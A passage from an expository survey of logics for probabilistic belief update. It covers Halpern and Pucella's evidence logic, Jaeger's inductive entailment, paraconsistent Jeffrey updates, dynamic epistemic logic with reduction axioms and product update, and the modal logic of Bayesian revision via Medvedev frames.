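Halpern and Pucella prove that their system is sound and complete, but it needs an unusual axiom to rule out weights that no channel can produce. Suppose one observation gives three hypotheses the weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the only other possible observation gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each set adds up to 1, but no channel produces both. To get such a channel, we would have to multiply each set by a constant so that the two resulting likelihoods add up to 1 for every hypothesis. Comparing the first two hypotheses shows that the second constant must be 0, and comparing the first and third shows that the first constant must also be 0, so the likelihoods would add up to 0 instead of 1.

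The extra axiom requires suitable constants to exist, so the language needs quantifiers over the real numbers. The decision procedure for the full language uses memory that grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Without quantifiers, the memory grows only polynomially, but Halpern and Pucella left open whether the weights have a complete set of axioms in that smaller language. Using the likelihoods c(h)(y) directly would avoid the problem, because the axioms would only have to require that the likelihoods for each hypothesis add up to 1. Halpern and Pucella prefer weights because they give a common scale for comparing evidence from different situations.

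Because the connecting axiom contains products, even linear formulas can require irrational probabilities. Suppose that only two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, have a non-zero prior probability, and that the observation gives h₁ a weight equal to its prior, h₂ a weight of 1/4, and the remaining weight to a third hypothesis, whose prior is 0. If the posterior of h₁ is 1/2, its prior must be (√17 − 1)/8, which is irrational. An early version of the paper assumed that small fractions would always suffice and so claimed that the problem for linear formulas was NP-complete, an error that Manfred Jaeger found.

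### Several observations in a row

P₀ and P₁ can describe only two states of belief. To handle sequences of observations, Halpern and Pucella replace them with one symbol P for the current probability and add an operator ○, where ○A means that A holds after the next observation. A new axiom gives the next probability in terms of the current probability and the weight of the evidence. Another combines the weights of successive observations by multiplying them, which requires the observations to be independent given the hypothesis. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, we can derive that heads followed by tails has the same weight as tails followed by heads.

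The axiom for the next probability uses the weight of the current observation, but under the paper's definitions it should use the weight of the next one. For example, suppose Alice's coin is fair with probability 1/2 and otherwise always lands heads, and it lands first heads, then tails. After heads, the probability of "fair" is 1/3. After tails it must be 1, but the axiom as printed uses the weight of heads again and gives 1/5. Putting ○ in front of the observation corrects the axiom.

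Even with this repair, ○ is not an update operator, because it refers to whatever the agent observes next in the actual course of events. We can derive "if the next result is positive, the new probability will be 9/85" and "if the next result is negative, it will be 1/115". But only one result occurs, so one of these statements has a false condition and is true for that reason alone. An operator such as ω|p describes the result of an update whether or not the agent performs it. Expressing hypothetical chains of updates with ○ would require a separate course of events for each chain.

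### Jaeger's second kind of entailment

Evidence often comes as new probabilities rather than an observation with known likelihoods. Jaeger gives the example of an unmanned spacecraft choosing between two landing sites. A safe landing has probability 0.95 at site A in calm weather, 0.6 at site A in a storm and 0.8 at site B. The craft runs a weather simulation a hundred times and uses the share of runs that end in a storm, q, as the probability of a storm. By Jeffrey's rule, the probability of a safe landing at site A is 0.6q + 0.95(1 − q), so A is the better choice if q is below 3/7. The craft can't get q by conditioning on its measurements, because no statistics exist for those exact measurements.

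Manfred Jaeger's *A Logic for Inductive Probabilistic Reasoning* (2005), reprinted in van der Hoek's collection *Uncertainty, Rationality, and Agency* (2006), builds this kind of inference into a logic. The language extends first-order logic, which can quantify over objects, and distinguishes how often something happens in a population from how strongly an agent believes it about an individual. For example, a statement of the first kind might be that 2.7% of drivers who drive between 10,000 and 20,000 miles a year have an accident within the next year, and one of the second kind that an agent is 60% sure Jones drives that much.

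The logic has two entailment relations. Strict entailment covers what follows by the laws of probability, such as a 40% probability that Jones drives some other distance. It gives no probability for an accident, because an agent could consistently believe that Jones drives far more carefully than others. Inductive entailment also assumes that beliefs about Jones stay as close to the statistics as the agent's information allows. The probability of an accident is then at least 0.6 · 0.027 = 0.0162. We can't give an exact value because we don't know the accident rate for other distances.

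Jaeger measures closeness by cross-entropy, another name for Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the beliefs first and the statistics second. His earlier paper, *A Logic for Default Reasoning About Probabilities* (1994), proves that minimising it gives Jeffrey's rule if the agent's information assigns probabilities to the cells of a partition. This is because the divergence splits into two parts. The first compares the probabilities of the cells, which the information fixes. The second is a weighted average of the divergences within the cells, which is smallest when the probabilities conditional on each cell match the statistics.

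In that paper's example, a viewer who tunes in to a mystery film thinks it is American with probability 0.2, French with 0.6 and English with 0.2. In the viewer's experience, 80% of American mystery films end happily, 10% of French ones and 50% of English ones. The logic gives a happy ending a probability of 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.32. Jaeger concedes that calling this Jeffrey's rule is somewhat loose, because Jeffrey wanted to change an agent's earlier beliefs. Here the statistics take the place of the prior.

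Minimising cross-entropy also works if the pieces of information overlap. Suppose the four combinations of rain and a wet street occur with the frequencies in our earlier example, and that an agent gives rain today a probability of 0.8 and a wet street 0.3. Jeffrey's rule can impose these only one after the other, but the logic imposes them together:

| | Statistics | Beliefs about today |
|---|---|---|
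| Rain and wet | 0.4 | 0.293 |
| Rain and dry | 0.1 | 0.507 |
| No rain and wet | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| No rain and dry | 0.4 | 0.193 |

Both target probabilities now hold, and the order of the two pieces of information makes no difference. But the logic can't describe an agent who first sets the probability of rain to 0.8 and later lets it fall to 0.63 because the street looks dry. The information about rain still applies, and the logic recalculates the beliefs from the statistics instead of changing the previous beliefs. To represent the sequence, we would have to replace the statistics with the intermediate distribution and delete the old information about rain.

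Further information about the individual can also cancel an inductive conclusion, though more statistics never do. If a reliable friend convinces the viewer that a happy ending has probability 0.5, the logic no longer entails that its probability is 0.32.

### How Jaeger obtains a complete system

Martín Abadi and Joseph Halpern showed that no proof system can be complete for logics of this kind if probabilities have to be real numbers. Jaeger gets around this by letting the probabilities in his models come from any logarithmic real-closed field. This is a number system that obeys the basic algebraic laws of the real numbers and has a function that behaves like a logarithm, which is needed to define cross-entropy. Some of these systems contain infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every fraction 1/n, so they can satisfy the infinite set of premises that had no solution in the real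 numbers.

With these additional models, Jaeger obtains proof systems for both kinds of entailment that are complete for the enlarged class of models. The real numbers are one of the permitted number systems, so every derivation is still correct for ordinary probabilities. However, a statement that is true for real-valued probabilities but fails in another permitted number system has no derivation.

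Jaeger shows that important properties of ordinary probabilities still hold in all the permitted systems. In particular, he proves the basic facts about minimising cross-entropy using the algebra of logarithms, whereas earlier proofs used calculus. Jeffrey's rule does not depend on the missing statements, because the argument that splits the divergence also uses only algebra.

The 1994 version also doesn't allow "or" between statements of belief in an agent's information. For example, if the statistics give a proposition probability 1/2, and the information is that its probability is "at most 0.2 or at least 0.8", then 0.2 and 0.8 are equally close to 1/2 and there is no unique posterior.

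### Missing and contradictory evidence

All these systems make the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. An agent who has heard nothing about A may want to give both a low probability, and an agent with conflicting reports may want to give both a high probability. First-degree entailment (FDE), a logic designed for a computer that collects information from unreliable sources, allows this. In each possible state, the evidence can support A, "not A", both or neither.

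J. Michael Dunn's earlier theory of probability for FDE treated events as independent, so one event could give no information about another. According to *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad dropped this assumption and defined Jeffrey's rule for both models and formulas. They proved the two definitions equivalent.

The main change is that a new probability for A no longer determines the update. Suppose an agent has the following evidence about a wet street, and the last column gives the probability of rain within each group of states:

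| Evidence about "wet" | Prior | Conflicts resolved | More conflicts | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3/4 |
| Only against | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1/2 |

The prior probability of "wet" is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and that of "not wet" is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Both updates raise "wet" to 0.6. If we use the four groups as the cells for Jeffrey's rule, however, the probability of rain rises from 0.45 to 0.5 when the conflicts disappear and falls to 0.4 when they increase. The agent therefore has to specify three numbers (the fourth follows from the total) instead of the one needed in classical logic.

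Conditioning on "wet" also no longer rules out "not wet". If the agent keeps only the states with evidence for "wet", "not wet" has a probability of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, because some of these states also contain evidence against "wet". However, if an agent's prior gives zero probability to both conflicting and missing evidence, Jeffrey's rule leaves them at zero, because it can't raise the probability of a cell from zero.

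FDE has no formula for "the evidence is only for A", because adding evidence against A would make such a formula false, and adding evidence never removes support from a formula built with "and", "or" and FDE's "not". To get the probability of "rain, and only evidence for wet", we therefore have to subtract P(rain & wet & not wet) from P(rain & wet).

*Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, published in August 2026, extends the approach to a stronger logic, LET_K⁺. This logic has a second, classical negation and an operator ∘, where ∘A means that the evidence about A is reliable. Reliable evidence can't be contradictory, so the operator divides "only for" and "only against" into a reliable and an unreliable part each, which makes six cells. Every cell now has its own formula. For example, "A and ∘A" describes reliable evidence for A. With these formulas as A₁, …, A₆ and new probabilities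 r₁, …, r₆, Jeffrey's rule again takes its familiar form:

new P(B) = r₁ · P(B & A₁)/P(A₁) + … + r₆ · P(B & A₆)/P(A₆)

The paper again contains a definition for models and one for formulas, with a proof that they agree.

The result is another probability function on the same formulas, so one can apply the rule again. But P and the update are defined outside LET_K⁺, whose formulas are about evidence and its reliability and contain no probabilities. One therefore can't use its derivation rules to show that the probability of rain falls to 0.4 in the table, or to compare the two updates that raise the probability of "wet" to 0.6.

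## Dynamic logics with an operator for updating

Dynamic epistemic logic makes the update part of the language by adding an operator [φ], read "after learning φ". The formula [φ]ψ means that ψ is true once the agent has learned φ. For the water pipes, [not middle](P(left) ≥ 3/4) means that the posterior probability of "left" is at least 3/4 once the agent has learned "not middle". Unlike Halpern and Pucella's ○, the operator describes the result of learning φ even if the agent never learns it, and one can write several in a row.

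### How reduction axioms work

Demey (2018), in *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models*, describes how to build such logics. One adds operators for learning to a static logic that has a complete proof system, then supplies reduction axioms, which rewrite a statement about the updated state as one about the state before the update.

The method is easiest to see without probabilities. Let Kψ mean that ψ follows from the agent's information. Kooi (2003), in *knowledge, chance, and change*, uses these axioms for an announcement φ that every agent hears and accepts:

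- [φ]p ↔ p, if p is an atomic fact
- [φ]¬ψ ↔ ¬[φ]ψ
- [φ](ψ & χ) ↔ ([φ]ψ & [φ]χ)
- [φ]Kψ ↔ K(φ → [φ]ψ)

The first axiom holds because learning about the world does not change it. The others move the operator inwards past one symbol at a time, until it reaches an atomic fact and the first axiom removes it. For example, [p]Kp means that the agent has the information p after learning it. The last axiom turns this into K(p → [p]p), and the first turns that into K(p → p), which is provable in the static logic.

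Completeness carries over from the static logic. Suppose a formula with update operators is true in all models. Using the axioms, we can prove it equivalent to a formula without these operators, which is therefore also true in all models. Because the static logic is complete, we can derive the second formula in it, and then derive the first from the equivalence. The only new work is to find a correct reduction axiom for each kind of static formula.

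### The axiom for probabilities

Kooi's static logic contains the linear inequalities of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo. For these the reduction axiom is:

P(φ) > 0 → ( [φ](a₁ · P(ψ₁) + … + aₙ · P(ψₙ) ≥ b) ↔ a₁ · P(φ & [φ]ψ₁) + … + aₙ · P(φ & [φ]ψₙ) ≥ b · P(φ) )

This is the product rule with the denominator multiplied out. To apply it to the pipes, suppose again that we know only that P(left) = 3 · P(right), and that "not middle" has non-zero probability.

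1. We want to derive [not middle](P(left) ≥ 3/4).
2. By the axiom, this is equivalent to P(not middle & [not middle]left) ≥ 3/4 · P(not middle).
3. "Left" is an atomic fact, so we can replace [not middle]left by "left". This gives P(not middle & left) ≥ 3/4 · P(not middle).

The static logic can already derive the last line from the premise, so the first line follows. The same steps with ≤ show that the posterior is exactly 3/4.

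The axiom also yields the composition law for facts. If A & B has non-zero probability, then

[A][B](P(C) ≥ q) ↔ [A](P(B & C) ≥ q · P(B)) ↔ P(A & B & C) ≥ q · P(A & B)

Starting with [B][A] leads to the same last inequality, so the order makes no difference.

Because every formula reduces to a static one, the operator adds no expressive power. Prior and posterior can occur in one formula, but not in one inequality, since all the terms of an inequality refer to the same state. To express that learning A does not lower the probability of B, we need a separate formula for every fraction q:

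P(B) ≥ q → [A](P(B) ≥ q)

No single formula will do, because the general condition needs a product of probabilities, as we saw.

Kooi proves that the system is sound, complete and decidable. However, removing the operators can make a formula exponentially longer if probability statements are nested. Kooi's bounds on the memory needed to decide validity therefore range from polynomial to exponential.

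### Learning something about one's own beliefs

In these logics, φ can itself be a statement about probabilities. Someone flips a fair coin, looks at it and tells the agent: "You give heads a probability above zero, but the coin landed tails." This is true at that moment, and the agent believes it. Let φ be this sentence. By the reduction axiom,

[φ](P(heads) > 0) ↔ P(φ & heads) > 0

The right side is false, because φ implies tails. After the announcement, the agent gives heads a probability of 0. This makes φ false, and the probability of φ is also 0. Yet the ordinary conditional probability of φ given φ is 1.

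The difference comes from the second operator in the axiom. The posterior probability of ψ is P([φ]ψ | φ), the probability that ψ will be true after the announcement, given that φ was true before it. For facts about the coin, the posterior equals P(ψ | φ), since [φ]ψ and ψ are then equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the two can differ when ψ contains probabilities, because the update changes those too.

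Van Benthem's *Conditional Probability and Update Logic* (2003) gives an example in which Bayes' theorem seems to fail. An observer considers three equally probable worlds, u, v and w. A proposition p is true only in u. Alice cannot tell u from v, and Bob cannot tell u from w. Let A be "Alice does not know whether p is true", which holds in u and v, and let B be "Bob knows whether p is true", which holds only in v.

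Announcing A rules out w, so Bob can tell the two remaining worlds apart and B has probability 1. Announcing B instead leaves only v, where Alice knows that p is false, so A has probability 0. If we read these two probabilities as the probability of B given A and of A given B, Bayes' theorem would require 1 = 0 · (1/3) / (2/3).

The theorem still holds for fixed predicates. If A stands for {u, v} and B for {v} throughout, both sides equal 1/2. But the sentence "Bob knows whether p is true" is true in one set of worlds before the announcement and in another after it. A calculus therefore has to distinguish sentences from the predicates they currently express, at least if agents can learn about beliefs.

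This also limits the derivation rules. We can derive [p](P(p) = 1) for every atomic fact p of non-zero probability, but we may not replace p by an arbitrary formula, as the coin example shows. The letter p in [φ]p ↔ p has to stand for a fact, so the usual rule of substituting any formula for a propositional variable fails.

Statements about other people's probabilities can be useful evidence. In a game that Kooi describes, player b guesses the result of a coin toss aloud, and then player a guesses. If they agree, they get 12 euros each. Otherwise the one who is right gets 30. The coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 1/3, and only b knows which. With the fair coin, player a should contradict b, for an expected 15 euros. With the other coin, b will guess tails, and contradicting b is worth only 10 euros on average. Player a therefore needs to know what probability b gives to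 tails, and the language can express an announcement of that probability.

### Evidence with probability zero

So far we have assumed that the agent gives φ a non-zero probability. With an operator, the case where φ has probability 0 is harder to avoid, because [φ]ψ should be true or false for every φ. Kooi considers several conventions for this case. If the update is left undefined, some formulas have no truth value, which complicates the proof system. If all the new probabilities are set to 0, even a logical truth gets probability 0, and setting them all to 1 contradicts additivity.

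Kooi chooses to let the agent ignore such evidence. The second reduction axiom covers this case:

P(φ) = 0 → ( [φ](a₁ · P(ψ₁) + … + aₙ · P(ψₙ) ≥ b) ↔ a₁ · P([φ]ψ₁) + … + aₙ · P([φ]ψₙ) ≥ b )

An agent who was certain of the middle pipe therefore remains certain of it after hearing "not middle". Kooi concedes that there is no compelling philosophical reason for this, except perhaps that the agent would not believe the news. In *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, Van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2009) instead set all the probabilities to 0, and the corresponding axiom replaces the inequality with 0 ≥ b. Both conventions permit a complete system, but they yield different theorems. "After learning φ, a logical truth has probability 1" is derivable for every φ under the first convention but not under the second.

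A more informative option is to take conditional probability as basic. A Popper function assigns a probability to S given T even if T has probability 0. An agent can give the middle pipe probability 1 and still consider the left pipe three times as probable as the right one if the middle is ruled out. After the agent learns "not middle", the left pipe has probability 3/4, whereas the ordinary definition of conditional probability leaves this value undefined.

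In 2008, Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets defined an update on such functions in which new evidence overrides the old beliefs it contradicts. They obtained a complete system for the part of the language about knowledge and full belief. But in 2016 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* listed complete axiomatisations of their full languages, with and without the update operator, as open problems.

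### Monty Hall's door as an event

Sometimes it matters how the evidence came about. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant chooses door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it, say door 3. The contestant learns that the host opened door 3, which is more informative than learning only that the car is not behind door 3. Learning only the latter would give doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each.

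Van Benthem's paper extended updating from announcements to events whose probability depends on the state. An event model lists the possible events and the probability of each in every state. It contains the same information as a channel. After the update, the possibilities are pairs of a state and an event. We multiply the prior probability of the state by the probability of the event in it, then normalise over the pairs that fit what the agent saw:

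| Car behind | Prior | Host opens 2 | Host opens 3 | Prior × probability of opening 3 | Posterior after door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kooi reaches the same answer with announcements alone, by treating "the host opens door 3" as a fact about the world and the rules of the game as premises. After the contestant has chosen door 1, the derivation runs as follows:

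1. P(open 3 & car 1) ≤ P(car 1) = 1/3.
2. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, so P(open 3 & car 2) = P(car 2) = 1/3.
3. Therefore P(open 3 & car 1) ≤ P(open 3 & car 2).
4. By the reduction axiom, [open 3](P(car 1) ≤ P(car 2)).

So switching to door 2 is never a disadvantage, however the host chooses when able to open either door. The exact figure of 2/3 also requires the host to choose between the two with equal probability. If the host always opened door 3 when possible, doors 1 and 2 would each have probability 1/2. Unlike the table alone, the derivation shows that only the figure of 2/3 needs the equal-probability premise.

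Event models are more convenient when a speaker could have said several true things. Kooi takes an example from Casper Albers, in which someone sees the result of a die and may say that it is odd, that it is even or that it is a multiple of three. The speaker says "even". Kooi notes that the probability of a six depends on the speaker's strategy, which an announcement operator does not represent. If the speaker chooses at random between the true options, they always say "even" after a two or a four, but only half the time after a six. The probability of a six is therefore (1/12) / (5/12) = 1/5, whereas updating only on the fact that the number is even gives 1/3.

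### Three kinds of probability

Van Benthem and Kooi's 2009 paper with Jelle Gerbrandy adds uncertainty about which event took place. Imagine a colleague reading a letter that either accepts or rejects a grant proposal. You can't read it, but the colleague looks smug, so you think it is probably an acceptance. An update of this sort uses three kinds of probability:

- The prior probability of each state.
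- The occurrence probability of each event in a given state.
- The observation probability, which measures how strongly the agent's experience points to each event.

Product update multiplies all three and normalises:

new probability of (s, e) = prior(s) · occurrence(e in s) · observation(e) / total

Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate product update with a hypochondriac who reads about a disease that affects 1 person in 100,000. The disease causes a swollen gland in 97% of patients, and the gland is never swollen in people without it. The hypochondriac feels the gland but can't tell whether it is swollen, and gives "swollen" and "normal" an observation probability of 50% each. These equal probabilities cancel, so the probability of disease stays at 1 in 100,000. If the observation probability of "swollen" were 80%, the probability of disease would rise to about 4 in 100,000.

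Adding up the new probabilities over the events shows that this is Pearl's rule, with the occurrence probabilities as the channel and the observation probabilities as the predicate on its outcomes. Jeffrey's rule would give very different answers. It would make "swollen" 50% probable, and since a swollen gland implies the disease, the disease would become at least 50% probable too. That would be absurd for someone who has merely failed to reach a conclusion, so the 50% must describe the quality of the observation, not the hypochondriac's final opinion.

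The reduction axiom for product update follows the same pattern as Kooi's. Let φ range over the conditions on which the occurrence probabilities depend, and let k(φ, e) be the occurrence probability of e under φ times its observation probability. For a fact ψ and a non-zero total, the axiom reduces "after the event, P(ψ) ≥ q" to:

the sum of k(φ, e) · P(φ & ψ) ≥ q · the sum of k(φ, e) · P(φ)

with both sums over all conditions and events. Take the unclear medical test, where "positive" has observation probability 3/4 and "negative" 1/4, whichever result is correct. For an ill person the constants add up to 5/8, and for a healthy person to 1/2. "After the unclear result, P(ill) ≥ q" then becomes

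5/8 · P(ill) ≥ q · (5/8 · P(ill) + 1/2 · P(healthy))

With a prior of 1/3 this holds for q up to 5/13, the answer we found with Pearl's rule.

Van Benthem and colleagues use the axiom to prove that their logic is complete relative to the static one. The static logic can be any complete system for the chosen class of models, provided it has linear inequalities and can express the constants. A language with only equations such as P(ψ) = r is too weak, because even a simple equation about the posterior reduces to one about a sum of several prior probabilities.

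This covers much of what Jacobs asks for, including soft evidence and channels. But the operator's name contains the whole event model, including its numbers, and the language has no variables for soft predicates or channels. We can derive that two particular pieces of soft evidence commute, by reducing both orders to the same inequality, but the general law remains a statement about the logic and not a formula in it.

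### Jeffrey's rule as a policy

Van Benthem and colleagues compare product update with Jeffrey's rule in an example adapted from Halpern. An object in a dark room has one of five equally probable colours, three light and two dark. An observation assigns a probability of 3/4 to its being dark. Under Jeffrey's rule, this becomes the new probability of "dark". Product update treats it as an observation probability and combines it with the prior of 2/5:

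(2/5 · 3/4) / (2/5 · 3/4 + 3/5 · 1/4) = 2/3

They see some merit in this compromise, since the story does not make clear that the agent should discard the prior. Still, they take seriously the fact that product update does not cover Jeffrey's rule, and propose a more general update with three weights α, β and γ between 0 and 1. If φ is the condition that holds in s, the numerator becomes

P(s | φ) · P(φ)^α · occurrence(e in s)^β · observation(e)^γ

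Weights of 1, 1 and 1 give product update. With weights of 0, 0 and 1, the agent disregards the prior probabilities of the conditions but keeps the proportions within each one. In the dark room this gives "dark" a probability of 3/4, as Jeffrey's rule requires.

The match depends on each condition producing a distinct event. If we apply the weights 0, 0 and 1 to the unclear test, with "ill" and "healthy" as the conditions, the exponent 0 removes the test's error rates along with the prior. The probability of illness is then 1/2, whereas Jeffrey's rule gives 13/35. To get 13/35, we have to include the true test result in the states and use "positive" and "negative" as the conditions. The same change turned the channel version of Jeffrey's rule into the original one.

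Van Benthem and colleagues also point out that, with their operators, an event conveys that its precondition was true beforehand, whereas Jeffrey's rule specifies what the probabilities must be afterwards. Such a specification works only if the evidence concerns facts. For example, no posterior can give probability 0.8 to "the street is wet and I give this less than an even chance", because the agent would then have to give a wet street a probability of at least 0.8, which would make the second half false.

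### Linear and polynomial reductions

Van Benthem and colleagues say that their completeness method extends to the weighted update if the static language can express the weighted probabilities.

Take first a soft predicate with the value a if A is true and b if it is false, where A and B are facts. By the definition of the Bayesian update, B has a posterior probability of at least q exactly if

a · P(B & A) + b · P(B & ¬A) ≥ q · (a · P(A) + b · P(¬A))

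provided the bracket on the right is not zero. As with the taps, this is linear because a, b and q are fixed numbers.

Now let Jeffrey's rule set the probability of A to λ, strictly between 0 and 1. If A and ¬A both have non-zero prior probability, the condition has the same form as in the example of the rain and the wet street:

λ · P(B & A) · P(¬A) + (1 − λ) · P(B & ¬A) · P(A) ≥ q · P(A) · P(¬A)

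No rearrangement removes the products in general. If we hold P(B & ¬A) fixed and vary P(A), the values of P(B & A) at which the two sides are equal lie on a curve, but a formula built from finitely many linear inequalities can only define a region with straight boundaries.

The products arise because the factor by which Jeffrey's rule multiplies the odds of A depends on P(A). If the premises of a derivation fix P(A) at a particular number, the products disappear, and the linear language is enough to reason about that update. A general reduction axiom needs the language with products. The method also works in that language, because applying it to a polynomial inequality and multiplying out the denominators gives another polynomial inequality. However, each Jeffrey update raises the degree, whereas updates with soft predicates keep a linear statement linear.

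Radical upgrade is a non-probabilistic relative of Jeffrey's rule. Its reduction axioms need no division, because an order of plausibility has no proportions to preserve. As Demey defines it, radical upgrade makes every world where A is true more plausible than every world where A is false, and keeps the old order within each group. The axioms use only conditional belief and knowledge. For example, after the upgrade the agent believes a fact B if and only if the agent previously believed B conditional on A, provided the agent had not ruled A out.

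### Later systems

Conradie, Frittella and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras*, move product update from classical to intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not a law. They do so because some truths depend on social procedures. For instance, a contract's validity may remain undetermined if the court declares that it has no authority to decide. In intuitionistic logic, an agent with little evidence either way can give both A and "not A" a low probability.

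Conradie and colleagues replace possible worlds with algebras of propositions and split product update into two steps. The first combines every state with every event and multiplies their probabilities. The second removes the combinations that cannot occur and normalises. They prove that their axioms are sound and complete, so the method does not depend on classical logic. They require every state and event to have non-zero probability, so the update never divides by zero.

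Two systems extend dynamic epistemic logic in other ways. *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026) combines probabilities with operators for programs, including programs run in sequence, and gives an axiomatisation. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) uses grades of belief, from the weakest acceptance to complete certainty.

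## Modal logics of what an agent can come to believe

A formula [φ]ψ of dynamic epistemic logic concerns one piece of evidence. We might also ask what will be true whatever the agent learns, or what the agent could come to believe given suitable evidence. Brown, Gyenis and Rédei (2018), in *The modal logic of Bayesian belief revision*, study these questions with ordinary modal logic, in which □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly".

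A Kripke frame is a set of worlds with a relation that specifies which worlds are accessible from which. The formula □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇φ is true if φ is true at at least one of them.

In Brown and colleagues' frames, each world is a probability distribution. The worlds accessible from ω are its Bayesian updates ω|A on sharp evidence A of non-zero probability. So □φ means φ is true whatever the agent learns, and ◇φ means the agent could learn something that makes φ true.

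### The frame for three pipes

An agent with the prior 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 for the water pipes can reach seven states of belief, including the prior itself:

| State | What the agent has learned | Left | Middle | Right | Accessible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMR | Nothing | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | All seven |
| LM | Not right | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 | LM, L, M |
| LR | Not middle | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | LR, L, R |
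| MR | Not left | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | MR, M, R |
| L | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | L |
| M | Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 | M |
| R | Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | R |

The letters of the language can stand for any property of a distribution. If φ means "left has probability 0 or at least 1/2", then φ is true in all seven states, so □φ is true at the prior. A law is a formula that is true at every world under every interpretation of its letters. Four well-known modal principles are laws here:

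- □φ → φ. The agent may learn something that was already certain, which changes nothing, so every state is accessible from itself.
- □φ → □□φ. By the composition law, two successive pieces of evidence have the same effect as their conjunction, so the agent can reach in one step whatever takes two.
- □◇φ → ◇□φ. The agent can always learn which pipe it was. After that no evidence changes anything, so φ, ◇φ and □φ all have the same truth value.
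- φ → ◇(φ & □(¬φ → □¬φ)). If φ is true, the agent can reach a state where φ is still true but can never return once lost. To find one, take an accessible state where φ is true and as few pipes as possible remain open. Any news that changes this state excludes another pipe, and φ is false from then on.

The first two principles define the modal logic S4. The third is McKinsey's axiom, and the fourth is equivalent to Grzegorczyk's.

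Other familiar principles fail. The formula φ → □◇φ fails because the agent can't always get back to something that is true now. For example, "right has probability 1/6" is true at the prior but can never be true again after the agent learns "not right". The formula ◇□φ → □◇φ fails because different evidence can lead to incompatible certainties. An agent can become permanently certain of the left pipe, but not after learning "not left".

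### Medvedev frames

The numbers in the table don't affect which states are accessible. Each state corresponds to the set of pipes still open, and the states accessible from it correspond to the non-empty subsets of that set. An agent who began with probability 1/3 for each pipe would have a frame of the same shape.

A Medvedev frame consists of all the non-empty subsets of a finite set, where T is accessible from S if T is a subset of S. The frames are named after Yuri Medvedev, who introduced a logic of "finite problems" in 1962. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry "Finitary verifiability", a formula belongs to his logic if one can solve every problem of that form knowing only the admissible solutions of its parts. That logic is intuitionistic, but it has a modal version based on the same frames.

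For a fixed number of possibilities, testing whether a formula is a law is easy in principle. With three pipes and two letters, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to make the letters true or false in the seven states, and a computer can try them all. Finding the laws that hold for every finite number of possibilities is harder. Brown and colleagues show that these are exactly the laws of the modal version of Medvedev's logic, and that they have no finite list of axioms.

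Maksimova, Skvortsov and Shehtman (1979) proved in *Impossibility of finite axiomatization of Medvedev's logic of finite problems* that Medvedev's intuitionistic logic cannot be finitely axiomatized. Valentin Shehtman extended the result to the modal version in 1990.

### Why no finite list suffices

Shehtman's proof uses frames called Chinese lanterns. The simplest useful one has three rows: a starting point, m middle points and two end points. Each point can reach itself and every point in later rows.

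We can try to copy a lantern by labelling each state of belief with one of its points, so that the labels accessible from a state are exactly the points accessible from its own label. This is impossible if m is greater than 4:

1. From a state with a middle label, the agent can reach both end labels. So the state leaves open a pipe whose certainty has one end label and a pipe whose certainty has the other. If the agent learns that it was one of these two pipes, the middle label stays the same, because no later point leads to both ends.
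2. Take two such pairs of pipes with different middle labels, both accessible from a single state with the starting label. The state that leaves open just the pipes in these pairs must also have the starting label, because only the starting point leads to two middle points. It has at most four pipes.
3. Now exclude pipes from this state for as long as it can keep the starting label. From the resulting state, there are at most four ways to exclude one more pipe, and each leads to at most one middle label. Every middle label must appear in this way, so there are at most four.

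Each further row doubles the limit, so a lantern with four rows can have at most eight points in its second row. Every finite lantern has a formula that is valid in exactly those frames that contain no copy of the lantern. The formulas for lanterns that exceed the limits are therefore laws of Bayesian learning.

Suppose someone proposes a list of axioms with only two letters. We can test them on two four-row lanterns, one with four points in its second row and the other with sixteen. Shehtman proved that every law of the logic holds in the smaller lantern, so the axioms hold there. Two letters allow only four combinations of truth values, so in the larger lantern we can merge all the second-row points that agree on both letters without changing the truth value of any formula. The axioms and everything derivable from them are therefore valid in the larger lantern too. But the law that forbids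 copying the larger lantern fails there, so it cannot be derived from the axioms.

With more letters, the same argument works for larger lanterns. Any finite list contains only finitely many letters, so no finite list is enough. Even an infinite list must use more and more letters.

### No computable list either

No computer can generate a complete list of axioms for Medvedev logic, even an infinite one. Almeida and Knudstorp (2026), in *Medvedev logic is undecidable*, and Pawlowski (2026), in *Medvedev Logic is Not Decidable. It is Π⁰₁-complete. Who Would Have Guessed?*, proved this independently in September 2026. Both papers use square tiles with rules about which may lie next to each other. No algorithm can determine, for every finite set of tile types, whether copies of them can cover the plane in a periodic pattern.

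Almeida and Knudstorp let some possibilities stand for columns and others for rows. A state that leaves open only one column and one row carries the tile for that position. For every set of tiles, they construct a formula that fails in some Medvedev frame if and only if the tiles have a periodic pattern. An algorithm for deciding which formulas are laws would therefore also solve the tiling problem. ChatGPT found the central construction in 45 minutes, and Claude verified the main argument in the proof checker Lean. Pawlowski, who also worked with AI systems, had set out to prove the opposite.

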